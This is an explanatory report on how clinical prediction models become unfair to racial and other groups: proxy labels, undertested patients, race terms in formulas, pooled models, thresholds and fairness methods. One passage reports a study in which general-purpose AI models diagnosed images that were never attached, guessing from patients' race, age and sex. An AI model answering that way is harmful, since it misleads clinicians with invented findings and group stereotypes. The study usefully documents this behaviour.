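In a June 2026 KFF interview, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since his study. Five months later, Runquist wrote in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (2026) that hospitals were adopting AI faster than they were building ways to detect inequity, while federal requirements were being narrowed. Runquist urged hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors before buying. Runquist also noted that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups, so a label that appears fair when Black and white patients are compared may still be unfair to other groups.

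### Auditing a label

To audit a label, a hospital needs patients' scores and their later records, but not the model's formula. Obermeyer makes this point in Healthcare Innovation by comparing an algorithm to a toaster oven, which people can judge by whether it does its job.

The hospital should first write down, in ordinary words, what it wants to know about patients and, next to that, what the model predicts (the label). If it wants to know who needs extra nursing but the model predicts total insurance payments next year, that mismatch is a possible source of unfairness. The hospital should then take patients with similar scores and compare the groups on the label and on several measures of what it wants to know. If the groups match on the label but differ on those measures, the label is the likely cause. If they differ on the label as well, the data or the model may also contribute.

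An audit needs several measures of health because each has a weakness. A count of chronic conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as kidney failure. Laboratory values exist only for people who had the test, emergency visits depend partly on how far away the hospital is, and patients' own reports depend partly on what they expect. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same gap between Black and white patients in the count of conditions and in measures of five diseases, so a flaw in one measure is unlikely to explain it. But measures taken from the same records can share a flaw. For example, if doctors never tested some Black patients for an illness, the true gap is larger than the audit shows.

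The programme can also distort the comparison, because it gives extra care to patients with high scores. If that care works, the patients who received it will look healthier than they would have without it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. An auditor can also look at patients just below the threshold, who had similar scores but were not automatically put forward for the programme.

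Most hospitals have few patients at the threshold, which limits what they can learn from comparing groups there. In the 2019 data, the top 3% included roughly 530 yearly records from Black patients. A hospital a tenth of the size would have about 50, so it should also compare the groups across the whole range of scores.

A replacement label needs the same audit as the original. Optum's combined index was a large improvement, but Black patients still had, in total, 7,758 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

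## Unequal testing and diagnosis: errors in recorded outcomes

The care programme that used cost as a proxy for health need had accurate cost records, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Even when a developer chooses the right disease to predict, the records can be inaccurate, because a disease usually enters a patient's record only after somebody tests for it. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues note in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis. A model trained on recorded diagnoses becomes unfair when doctors miss a larger share of cases in some groups than in others, because it then understates those groups' risk more. If doctors missed the same share in every group, the model would understate everyone's risk in the same proportion.

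Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes known only for patients whom someone decided to test or treat. The developer still has to do something about the other patients, and a common choice is to count them as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write this rule as

ỹ = y · t

Here y is 1 if the patient is truly ill and 0 if not, t is 1 if someone tested the patient and 0 if not, and ỹ is the label in the dataset. An untested ill patient gets the label 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a healthy patient. Some disease definitions include this rule. Several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, require a blood culture, so a patient who never had one cannot count as a case.

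### A true risk of 20%, recorded as 12%

Suppose a hospital serves 1,000 city patients and 1,000 rural patients, and 200 in each group have a certain disease. Doctors test 90% of the ill city patients but only 60% of the ill rural patients, who live further from the laboratory.

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly ill | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Ill, tested and recorded as ill | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |
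| Ill, untested and recorded as healthy | 20 | 80 |

If its features distinguish the two groups, a model that fits these records perfectly will predict an average risk of 18% for city patients and 12% for rural patients. These predictions understate the true risk by 2 percentage points for city patients and 8 for rural patients. The model would still appear well calibrated for both groups in a subgroup audit, because the audit compares predictions with the same faulty records. Training on ten times as many of these records would not change the average predictions.

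Suppose the hospital offers preventive treatment to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%, and that doctors miss the same share of a group's cases at every level of risk. A city patient then qualifies at a true risk of about 17%, but a rural patient has to reach 25%.

The error could also grow if doctors use the predictions to decide whom to test. Rural patients would then get fewer tests, and the next records would show even less illness among them. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) warned of this loop in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* but did not measure it in a working hospital.

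### How much testing differs

Chang and colleagues distinguish unequal testing rates from undertesting, which means less testing at the same level of risk. Unequal rates can be justified, since older patients often need more tests. A group that is ill more often can be undertested even when testing rates are equal.

In records of 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients at a Boston hospital, Black patients were less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were.

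Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits more closely at the same hospital and at the University of Michigan. They paired each Black patient's visit with one by a white patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency on arrival). In Boston, this reduced the gap in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients had a blood culture in 10.3% of visits and Black patients in 9.5%. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage; they had one in 19.3% of visits, compared with 17.2% for white patients. The Michigan results were similar.

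These gaps are much smaller than the one in the city and rural example, but that example concerns the share of ill patients who get a test, while the study could only count tests among all patients. If the additional blood cultures in white patients all went to people without an infection, Black patients lost no diagnoses. If most of those cultures found infections, the records understate infection in Black patients by several per cent. The team says that nobody can measure the effect on a model without knowing the true diagnoses. The comparison also excluded about half of Black patients' visits in Boston because they had no match.

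Chang and colleagues (2022) used proofs and simulated patients to work out when missed cases make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. If both groups have the same features and the same risks, the model ranks both equally well, however unequal the testing. If one group is at higher risk, undertesting the lower-risk group has little effect, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.01. Undertesting the higher-risk group created a gap that grew as testing became more unequal, because most of the ill patients belonged to that group. A gap can also appear when the same symptoms indicate different risks in different groups, as they may for heart attacks in women and men.

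The proofs assume that doctors test nearly everyone above a certain level of risk and few people below it, but real testing is less orderly. A model can also treat a group unfairly without any gap in AUROC. For example, multiplying every rural patient's predicted risk by 0.6 keeps them in the same order, so the group's AUROC does not change, but many of them no longer qualify for treatment.

### Heart patients whom nobody tested

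A developer can avoid counting untested patients as healthy by leaving them out of the training data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how badly this can go wrong. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, gives early evidence. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries (catheterisation), but only in patients they already suspect have the syndrome.

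The team took three existing ECG models and trained them further on real emergency patients who had been through catheterisation at a US hospital. The label was whether the patient received a stent or a bypass operation within ten days. Among such patients, the models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The team then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits with neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no label, so the team looked at major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUROCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing, because patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. Patients with higher scores also tended to have fewer deaths.

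Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reasons patients are tested. A patient with a normal ECG has catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as severe pain or a high troponin level. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal result as a warning sign, even though it is mostly reassuring in untested patients.

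In a simulation, the reversal appeared only when doctors tested selectively and some cases also left no sign on the ECG. The AUROC among untested patients then fell to 0.38. Giving more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested ones did not help when the weights were based on the ECG alone. The AUROC rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the other information behind the doctors' decisions, but real developers often lack that information.

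The choice of diagnosis mattered too. The team trained separate models for separate diagnoses on real data from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had catheterisation, and applied them to the untested US patients. A model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, reached 0.709, while a model for unstable angina, which often does not, reached 0.310. A simpler cause of the second result may be that patients with heart attacks counted as negative examples of unstable angina. If so, the model could have learned to give high scores to people who did not look as if they were having a heart attack. The angina model also ranked catheterised US patients worse than chance (0.402), which fits this explanation, but the explanation does not cover the three models trained on stents and bypasses.

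Schubert and colleagues compared tested with untested patients, and did not compare the sexes or racial groups. But Chang and Wiens note that doctors have undertested women for heart disease. If that is true where such a model is used, the patients it ranks badly will include more women than men with the same disease.

### Two explanations for the same records

In the city and rural example, the records show a risk of 18% for city patients and 12% for rural patients. They would show the same figures if doctors tested 90% of ill patients in both groups and the true rural risk was 13.3%. The model would then understate rural risk by only 1.3 points, and a correction that raised it to 20% would create a larger error. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) make the general point in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell a rare condition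 from one that doctors seldom record.

When many people go untested, the range of possible disease rates can be very wide. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5%, if none of the untested women had cancer, to about 50%, if all of them did. The higher figure is not believable, but ruling it out requires knowledge about breast cancer beyond these test results.

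Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the point to audits. Without assumptions about how doctors choose whom to test, an audit can only place a model's accuracy and fairness within a range. An exact figure requires assuming that, among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to test is unrelated to who is ill, and that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. Even without exact figures, Liu and colleagues show for one pair of measures that when the records rule out a model as one of the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness, it is possible to construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

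### Corrections and what they assume

Each correction uses information from outside the records. Balachandar and colleagues used published statistics to fix the overall rate of breast cancer at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. Without that figure, the risk their model predicted rose and then fell with age, contrary to decades of research. Britain invites women to screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are unusual and often at high risk. The study used real data, and the best check on the model came from untested women who returned for a later visit. By then, cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk as in the fifth with the lowest (4.1% against 1.6%). However, women who return may differ from those who don't.

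Shanmugam and Pierson estimate only how much more common a condition is in one group than in another. They assume that patients with the same symptoms have the same true risk in every group, and that a group's recorded risk is this true risk multiplied by the share of its cases that doctors record. If city and rural patients with the same symptoms have recorded risks of 18% and 12%, the method attributes the whole difference to recording. It performed well on invented illnesses added to real hospital visits. They then applied it to real records of intimate partner violence, of which doctors record an estimated 25% of cases. They found higher rates among unmarried patients, which agrees with earlier research, but they could not check the result against true rates because those are unknown.

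Chang and Wiens estimate each untested patient's chance of illness, use the estimate as a provisional label, retrain the model and repeat. Their method treats a missing test as stronger evidence of health in the kinds of patients doctors usually test. In one fully simulated dataset, it achieved an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were counted as healthy. Training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815. The team also used data from 5,301 real intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, and hid some of the results according to simulated testing rules. The method's AUROC for sepsis was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results. But the difference in performance between Black and white patients was larger than with three of the eight alternative methods.

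Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues address late diagnosis with a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between states over time and that nobody observes directly. The states here are no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period, a patient may move to the next state and may have a test that reveals the current one. The researchers estimate the rates of onset, progression and testing that best explain the recorded test results. If doctors mostly find a group's disease at a late stage, they probably tested that group too seldom at the early stage. The researchers then estimate who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored group, fill in those diagnoses, and train a new model on them.

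In the main simulation, each run had 50,000 patients. A fifth belonged to a group in which people with early disease were half as likely to be tested in each period. An ordinary model had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.34 in that group, meaning 34% more people would have had a diagnosis under equal testing than the model predicted. The correction brought the ratio to 1.02, but it did less well when the simulation violated its assumptions. When tests missed 5% to 10% of cases, the ratio was 1.20. When disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the ratio was 0.90, so the corrected model overstated that group's risk.

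The case study used the real records of 123,460 UK Biobank participants to predict chronic kidney disease over five years. Diabetes had by far the largest effect on testing, multiplying the odds of a urine test in any six months by about ten. Women's odds of a test were about 31% lower than men's. Among people without diabetes, the correction moved the observed-to-expected ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. However, the "observed" cases included those that the method itself had filled in for untested people, so the 1.01 shows that the new model agrees with the method's own estimates. Better support comes from two estimates that are close to those in other studies: about four years from early to late disease, and 58% of cases diagnosed.

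All four methods assume that a positive result is correct, and none can provide much information about a kind of patient whom doctors never test. The table lists each method's other assumptions.

| Correction | Further assumptions | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Balachandar and colleagues | The overall disease rate is known, and at least one feature affects testing only through risk | The published rate may itself leave out undiagnosed cases |
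| Shanmugam and Pierson | The same symptoms mean the same risk in every group, and doctors miss cases at random within a group | Doctors may miss mild cases more often than severe ones |
| Chang and Wiens | Recorded features explain who is ill, and group membership affects only testing | A doctor may order a test because of something nobody wrote down |
| Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues | Disease progresses at the same rate in everyone, and late disease is equally likely to be found in every group | Fast progression can look like infrequent testing |

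Records can sometimes disprove such an assumption, but they cannot confirm it. Suppose a more serious set of symptoms has a recorded risk of 27% in the city and 18% in the countryside. The rural figure is again two thirds of the city one, as Shanmugam and Pierson's method requires. If it were half, the records would contradict the method's assumption. But the same figures would appear if rural patients' true risk were a third lower at every level of symptoms. The data would then pass the check even though the correction was wrong.

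### Data collection or outcome definition?

Errors from unequal testing could belong to data collection, because doctors decide whom to test before a developer sees any data, or to outcome definition, because the developer then counts untested patients as healthy. In Suresh and Guttag's scheme, the answer depends on how the developer treats untested patients. Leaving them out makes the sample unrepresentative, while counting them as healthy puts errors in the label. Outcome definition seems the better place for the second case, because the developer's rule replaces a missing result with a wrong one. Dropping the rule would still leave the result missing, and only more testing can supply it.

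Wherever unequal testing belongs, it meets the first two criteria for a distinct source, like the missing diagnoses in the earlier example of 300 ill patients. A hospital can also distinguish it from a poor proxy. Testing people recorded as healthy would reveal wrong labels, whereas rechecking the bills behind a cost label would not.

Chang and colleagues point out that redefining the outcome, which helped when the label was cost, is less useful when the label already names the right disease. It still helps when a developer can switch to an outcome that needs no test, such as death. Testing every patient, however, would not have helped a model that predicted cost.

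Adding patients' group to a model can help correct for a faulty feature, but it can do harm when doctors record the outcome unevenly. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model for bowel cancer in which the quality of the recorded family history varied by race. Adding race as a feature improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group. With unevenly recorded outcomes, a model that did not distinguish city from rural patients would predict 15% for both. Adding that distinction would lower the prediction for rural patients to 12%, further from the true 20%.

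### Finding the missed cases

To check for unequal testing, a hospital can start by counting tests by group, as it would to find missing features, but it should compare patients with similar symptoms. The stage of disease at diagnosis is another clue, which cancer researchers already use to study delays in diagnosis. If doctors tend to find a group's cancers late, the group may have had too few tests earlier, but its cancers may also grow faster.

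*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the share of each group a model selects can be calculated directly, even when most true labels are missing. Comparing these shares therefore requires no outcome data. A large difference between groups is a reason to look further, but it does not show which group has the more accurate predictions.

The next step is to compare the model's scores with outcomes that are recorded whether or not anyone ordered a test. Deaths were one of the outcomes that exposed the failure of the ECG models. If rural patients with a predicted risk of 12% die as often as city patients with a predicted risk of 18%, missed diagnoses may be the reason, but so may worse treatment or other illnesses. Death records are also little help in checking for missed diagnoses of a condition such as endometriosis, which rarely kills.

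The most direct check is to test a random sample from each group, including people recorded as healthy. In the city and rural example, testing 500 such people from each group would find about 12 missed cases in the city and 45 in the countryside. If the true risk were 1% instead of 20%, samples of the same size would find about two rural cases and perhaps one in the city, so the hospital would have to test many thousands of people. Some people will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. A hospital could not justify performing an invasive procedure such as heart catheterisation on people chosen at random, so it would have to rely on what happens to untested patients later.

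## Model building: inputs, pooling, thresholds and fairness constraints

The way a model is built can make it unfair, even when a hospital has done all it can about missing records, faulty instruments and missed diagnoses. Many people who work on machine learning believe that unfairness comes only from data, but two models trained on the same records to predict the same label can differ in the errors they make for each group.

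In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) trained seven kinds of model to predict which patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would have a stroke within two years. The random forest and XGBoost models, which both combine many decision trees, each reached an AUROC of 0.824. The team compared groups defined by race and sex using the equalised-odds gap, which is usually the larger of the between-group differences in sensitivity and false positive rate. The gap was 0.063 for the random forest and 0.500 for XGBoost.

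The exact figures may be unreliable. A simple decision tree in the same comparison had a gap of 1.000, which would mean it flagged every stroke in one group and none in another. That is hard to believe unless some groups had very few strokes. But every model used the same records and label, so these can't explain why one gap was eight times the other.

A developer can choose between the models even if the data are to blame for the gap in each. It may be true that neither model would have had a gap if the groups' records had been alike, but the developer cannot make the groups alike.

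### Race as an input

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A formula combines the result with age and sex to give an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower eGFR means worse function. The older US formulas also multiplied Black patients' eGFR, one by 1.159 and another by 1.210 (HCPLive, 2026). The researchers who fitted them had found that Black participants had better kidney function, on average, than white participants with the same creatinine level.

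The multiplier mattered most at fixed cut-offs. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients can start to collect waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls below 20. A white patient with an eGFR of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex had an eGFR of 21 or 22 and had to wait until the figure before multiplication fell to about 17.

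A task force of kidney specialists recommended a formula for estimating kidney function without race in 2021, and the US transplant network required one for new patients from 2022. In 2023 the network also told transplant programmes to restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost. *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a study of the effect in 181,314 candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that the policy affected 27% of Black candidates and led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates. If the whole gain went to candidates who got time back, they received about 20 more transplants per 1,000.

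Other candidates did not become less likely to get a kidney. Khazanchi warned that this may be because more kidneys became available in those years, so it doesn't prove that the policy harmed no one. The correction also worked best for people with good records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre, 109 were credited with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. Another 104 had no laboratory results to prove when they would have qualified.

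A spirometer measures how much air a patient can breathe out, and software compares this with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many versions of the software lowered the expected amount for Black patients. Suppose the expected amount is 4 litres, and the software lowers it by 15% to 3.4 litres for a Black patient. If that patient breathes out 3 litres, they score 88% of the expected amount instead of 75%, so a clinic that treats anything under 80% as abnormal would consider the result normal. According to Durham (2025), the adjustment makes it harder for Black patients to get on the waiting list for a lung transplant.

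The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean estimated a woman's chance of success if she tried labour. Its inputs included her age, height, weight, earlier births, and answers to "African-American?" and "Hispanic?". A yes to either question could lower the estimate drastically, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Researchers remove race from childbirth calculator in effort to advance equity* (2021). A doctor who relied on it might steer a Black woman towards another caesarean when a white woman with the same history would have tried labour. The developers replaced it in 2021 with a version that does not include race.

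Including a race term in a model can increase care as well as reduce it. The older US calculator for heart disease estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors, and KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that this may have led doctors to prescribe more statins to them. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor, welcomes the race-free equations that became the standard in March 2026. The effect of this change on Black patients depends on whether the extra statins were preventing heart attacks.

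The change is far from complete. Durham counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025, along with 15 medications and several devices and laboratory tests. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from such tools. Even the 2021 kidney formula has spread unevenly between health systems (McGovern, *From Equation to Equity*, 2026).

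### The case for keeping race

Using race as an input can correct for poorer records, as it did in a bowel cancer model where recorded family history was less reliable for some groups. Race can also stand in for unrecorded causes of illness, such as poverty or pollution. If a developer removes race, the model may underestimate a group's risk, and members of that group may then miss out on screening.

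Madison Coots and colleagues at Harvard studied how much including race in risk models matters, using heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer as examples. Models with race were better calibrated across racial and ethnic groups, according to AJMC's *Study Examines the Role of Race in Disease Risk Models*. But *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) reports that the benefit to patients was smaller than expected.

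This result is less surprising given that race mostly changes decisions for people near the threshold, where screening and not screening are almost equally good. Suppose the cost of screening one person is a tenth of the benefit of finding one case, so that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 10%. A model without race estimates a 9% risk for 1,000 people whose true risk is 11%, so they are not screened. Screening them would have found 110 cases at a cost equal to the benefit of finding 100, so the net loss is equivalent to missing 10 cases.

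This reasoning doesn't settle whether the kidney multiplier was justified. Patients collect waiting time at an eGFR of 19 but not at 21, so a small error near the cut-off can lose them years of waiting time. The study also assumed that screening costs the same, and that finding a case brings the same benefit, for everybody. Where a race term corrects for bad records, improving the records would be fairer, but patients have to be treated in the meantime.

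### One model for unlike groups

If creatinine relates to kidney function differently in two groups, a formula that omits race will overestimate kidney function in one group and underestimate it in the other. The same problem arises whenever a developer fits one model to groups in which the same symptom means different things.

Suppose 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B arrive at a hospital, half of each group with chest pain and half with breathlessness. The sign of a serious disease is chest pain in group A and breathlessness in group B. The records are complete and every diagnosis is correct, but the model doesn't use group as a feature.

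| | Group A: true risk | Group B: true risk | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 40% (180 of 450) | 10% (5 of 50) | 37% |
| Breathlessness | 10% (45 of 450) | 40% (20 of 50) | 13% |

The predictions are right on average across all 1,000 patients but close to the truth only in group A. If the hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it finds 180 of the 225 ill patients in group A (80%) and 5 of the 25 in group B (20%).

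More records in the same proportions would not help, and giving the two groups equal weight would be worse, because the model would then predict 25% for everybody. Letting the model interpret each symptom differently for each group does help. The hospital would then treat the breathless patients in group B and find 20 of the 25. So pooling can cause harm even when the data and labels are perfect. Real groups rarely differ this sharply, and the harm shrinks as they become more alike.

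Separate models also have drawbacks. The estimate for breathless patients in group B rests on 50 people, so a recorded risk of 40% could easily reflect a true risk of 30% or 50%. In the stroke study, Souligne and colleagues combined separate models for each group with reweighted training data. For one type of model, a support vector machine, the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.174 to 0.138, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.798 to 0.759. A developer can compromise by sharing most of the model between groups and fitting separate terms only for features whose meaning is known to differ.

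### Who gains when the threshold moves

A single well-calibrated model can favour either of two groups, depending on where the hospital sets the threshold. For example, if the model assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it might give 800 men and 500 women a 5% risk of illness, 100 men and 400 women a 15% risk, and 100 of each a 30% risk. With good calibration, 85 of the men and 115 of the women would be ill.

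| Threshold | Ill men found | Ill women found | Well men flagged | Well women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 of 85 (35%) | 30 of 115 (26%) | 70 | 70 |
| 10% | 45 of 85 (53%) | 90 of 115 (78%) | 155 | 410 |

The model looks worse for women at the higher threshold and much worse for men at the lower one, although its AUROC is the same at both. Lowering the threshold finds 60 more ill women and 15 more ill men, with between five and six additional false alarms for each extra case in both sexes. If a flag leads to a phone call from a nurse, women gain the most. If it leads to a biopsy, 340 more healthy women and 85 more healthy men have an unnecessary one.

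The hospital could set a separate threshold for each sex to make sensitivity more similar for men and women. A man and a woman with the same 15% risk might then get different treatment, which is one form of the conflict between fairness measures.

A threshold therefore expresses a judgement about harm. If missing a case is c times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag a patient whose risk p satisfies

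c × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + c)

If missing a case is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is a predicted risk of 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. A software default of 50% gives the two errors equal weight, which few doctors would accept for a stroke.

The loss function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, can matter as much. For example, a model might predict the yearly cost of care for two groups of patients. In the first group, every patient costs $5,000. In the second, nine in ten cost $1,000 and the tenth has a crisis that costs $41,000, so the average is also $5,000. With group as the only input, a model that minimises squared error predicts the average, which is $5,000 for everyone. A model trained on the same data and label to minimise absolute error predicts the median, which is $5,000 for the first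 group and $1,000 for the second. If a hospital used this second model to give out extra care, people who mostly see a doctor in an emergency would go to the bottom of the list.

### Fixes before, during and after training

Developers can also build a fairness rule into the model. Chinta and colleagues sort methods for doing this by when they act, and Souligne and colleagues tested twelve methods.

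Some fairness methods change the data before training. Reweighting gives more weight to patients whose combination of group and outcome is rarer than it would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Another method creates extra, synthetic patient records by blending those of similar real patients. A third, called massaging, changes the labels of some borderline patients to even out the groups' recorded rates of the outcome. This is reasonable if the labels were wrong, but if one group really is ill more often, it replaces correct diagnoses with false ones.

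During training, a developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

A larger λ gives more weight to fairness. After training, the developer can still adjust the scores or thresholds for each group without changing the model.

The methods usually helped on artificial data that the team had designed to contain the fault each method was meant to correct. The equalised-odds gap fell by an average of 0.018 with one method and 0.033 with several combined. On the real stroke data, only 22.3% of the single methods reduced the gap, and on average it grew by 0.072. Combinations reduced the gap in 26.2% of cases, but on average it grew by 0.163.

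One likely reason is that nobody knew which fault the stroke data contained. Another is that the test patients came from different states and later years. About 15% of them had a stroke, compared with 7% of the development patients, and 28% were Black, compared with 9%. A correction tuned to the development patients may therefore have been wrong for the test patients. Even so, the best method, which combined reweighting with an ensemble of models trained on balanced samples, cut the random forest's gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while its AUROC fell only from 0.824 to 0.813. The best result of many attempts is usually partly due to luck, so this one needs to be tested on new data.

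### Equality by making one group worse off

A rule that requires only equal results can be met by harming the group that does better. The earlier model found 270 of 300 ill patients in one group and 180 of 300 in the other. Lowering the first figure to 180 would close the gap, but ninety more patients would go undiagnosed and nobody would benefit. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model can reach equalised odds this way, and other researchers call it levelling down.

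A small gap between groups can also mean that a model works badly for everyone, since random guessing would produce almost no gap. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced differences in accuracy between groups by 69%, but overall accuracy was 53.15%. If 44% of their test patients had glaucoma, as in another glaucoma test set, labelling every patient healthy would have been 56% accurate.

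In *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid levelling down with a method called CMAC-MMD. *npj Digital Medicine* published the method in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) reported it as a challenge to the idea that fairness reduces accuracy. CMAC-MMD is used to train vision-language models, which compare an image with written descriptions of possible diagnoses. For each training image, it measures how much better the correct description fits than the best wrong one. It adds a penalty when the distribution of this margin differs between groups, so that the model should be equally decisive about all of them. The method needs patients' age, sex or race during training but not when a doctor uses the model.

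The team tested it on photographs of skin lesions from six groups defined by age and sex. The gap below is the difference between the highest and lowest sensitivity among these groups.

| Training method | AUROC | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| GroupDRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Resampling | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.28 |
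| CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 0.26 |

GroupDRO is designed to help the worst-off group, but it lowered the AUROC for women aged 40 or under, which was already the lowest of any group, from 0.84 to 0.83. CMAC-MMD raised it to 0.97. CMAC-MMD also missed fewer cancers than ordinary training in every group (46 of 379 in total, compared with 64), so the improvement did not come from making results worse for other groups.

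The reported reduction in the gap is less certain. The young women had 13 cancers and the young men had 8, so one more missed cancer lowers a group's sensitivity by 8 points or more. The numbers of missed cancers in each group also imply a smaller reduction, from about 0.28 to 0.20. Ordinary reweighting, a much simpler method, did almost as well.

The gains on glaucoma were modest. The sensitivity gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31, but the new model still missed 521 of 721 cases by the team's counts, compared with 549 before. Fairness to women and to older people does not guarantee fairness to older women, and a rival method that dealt with age, sex and race one after another increased the gap between such combined groups to 0.66.

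### Race in the image, and fairness at the next hospital

Leaving race out of a model's inputs may not remove information about it. Feng and colleagues point out that postcodes and medical images can both stand in for race. In 2022, a team led by the radiologist Judy Gichoya reported that models could learn to identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do by eye.

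A model's ability to detect race from an X-ray is harmless by itself, but it becomes a problem if a disease model uses signs of race as a shortcut and so gives different scores to patients whose lungs look the same. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* found that vision-language models missed disease in Black women and other disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, although researchers dispute how to interpret such gaps in X-ray data.

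Researchers can test newer general-purpose models more directly by removing the image altogether. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only a description of the patient and asked them to diagnose an image that was never attached. They often named a disease anyway, and the disease they named depended on the description. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every reply about a 65-year-old white man's "skin mole", and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, from a 32-year-old Black woman's missing X-ray. Melanoma is more common in white people and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so these are guesses from group averages. The experiment does not show how much the models rely on such guesses when they do have an image. The effect also depended on wording, since Claude's skin diagnoses stopped following the patient description when the question mentioned a "skin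 lesion" instead of a "skin mole".

Any fairness gained by removing signs of race during training may not last when the model is used elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), which found that a model's fairness on the data it was developed with was weakly or even negatively correlated with its fairness on data from elsewhere. A hospital that buys the model with the smallest fairness gap in the developer's tests may therefore be no better off than if it had ignored the gap.

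The newer method did better on this test. When Zhang and colleagues applied their skin model to a separate collection of about 12,000 images, the sensitivity gap was 0.15, compared with 0.23 after ordinary training. But the AUROC of both models fell steeply, to 0.76 and 0.77. The fairer model kept its fairness advantage but became much less useful for everyone. Results from one outside collection also can't show that the advantage will hold in general.

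### Comparing models on the same data

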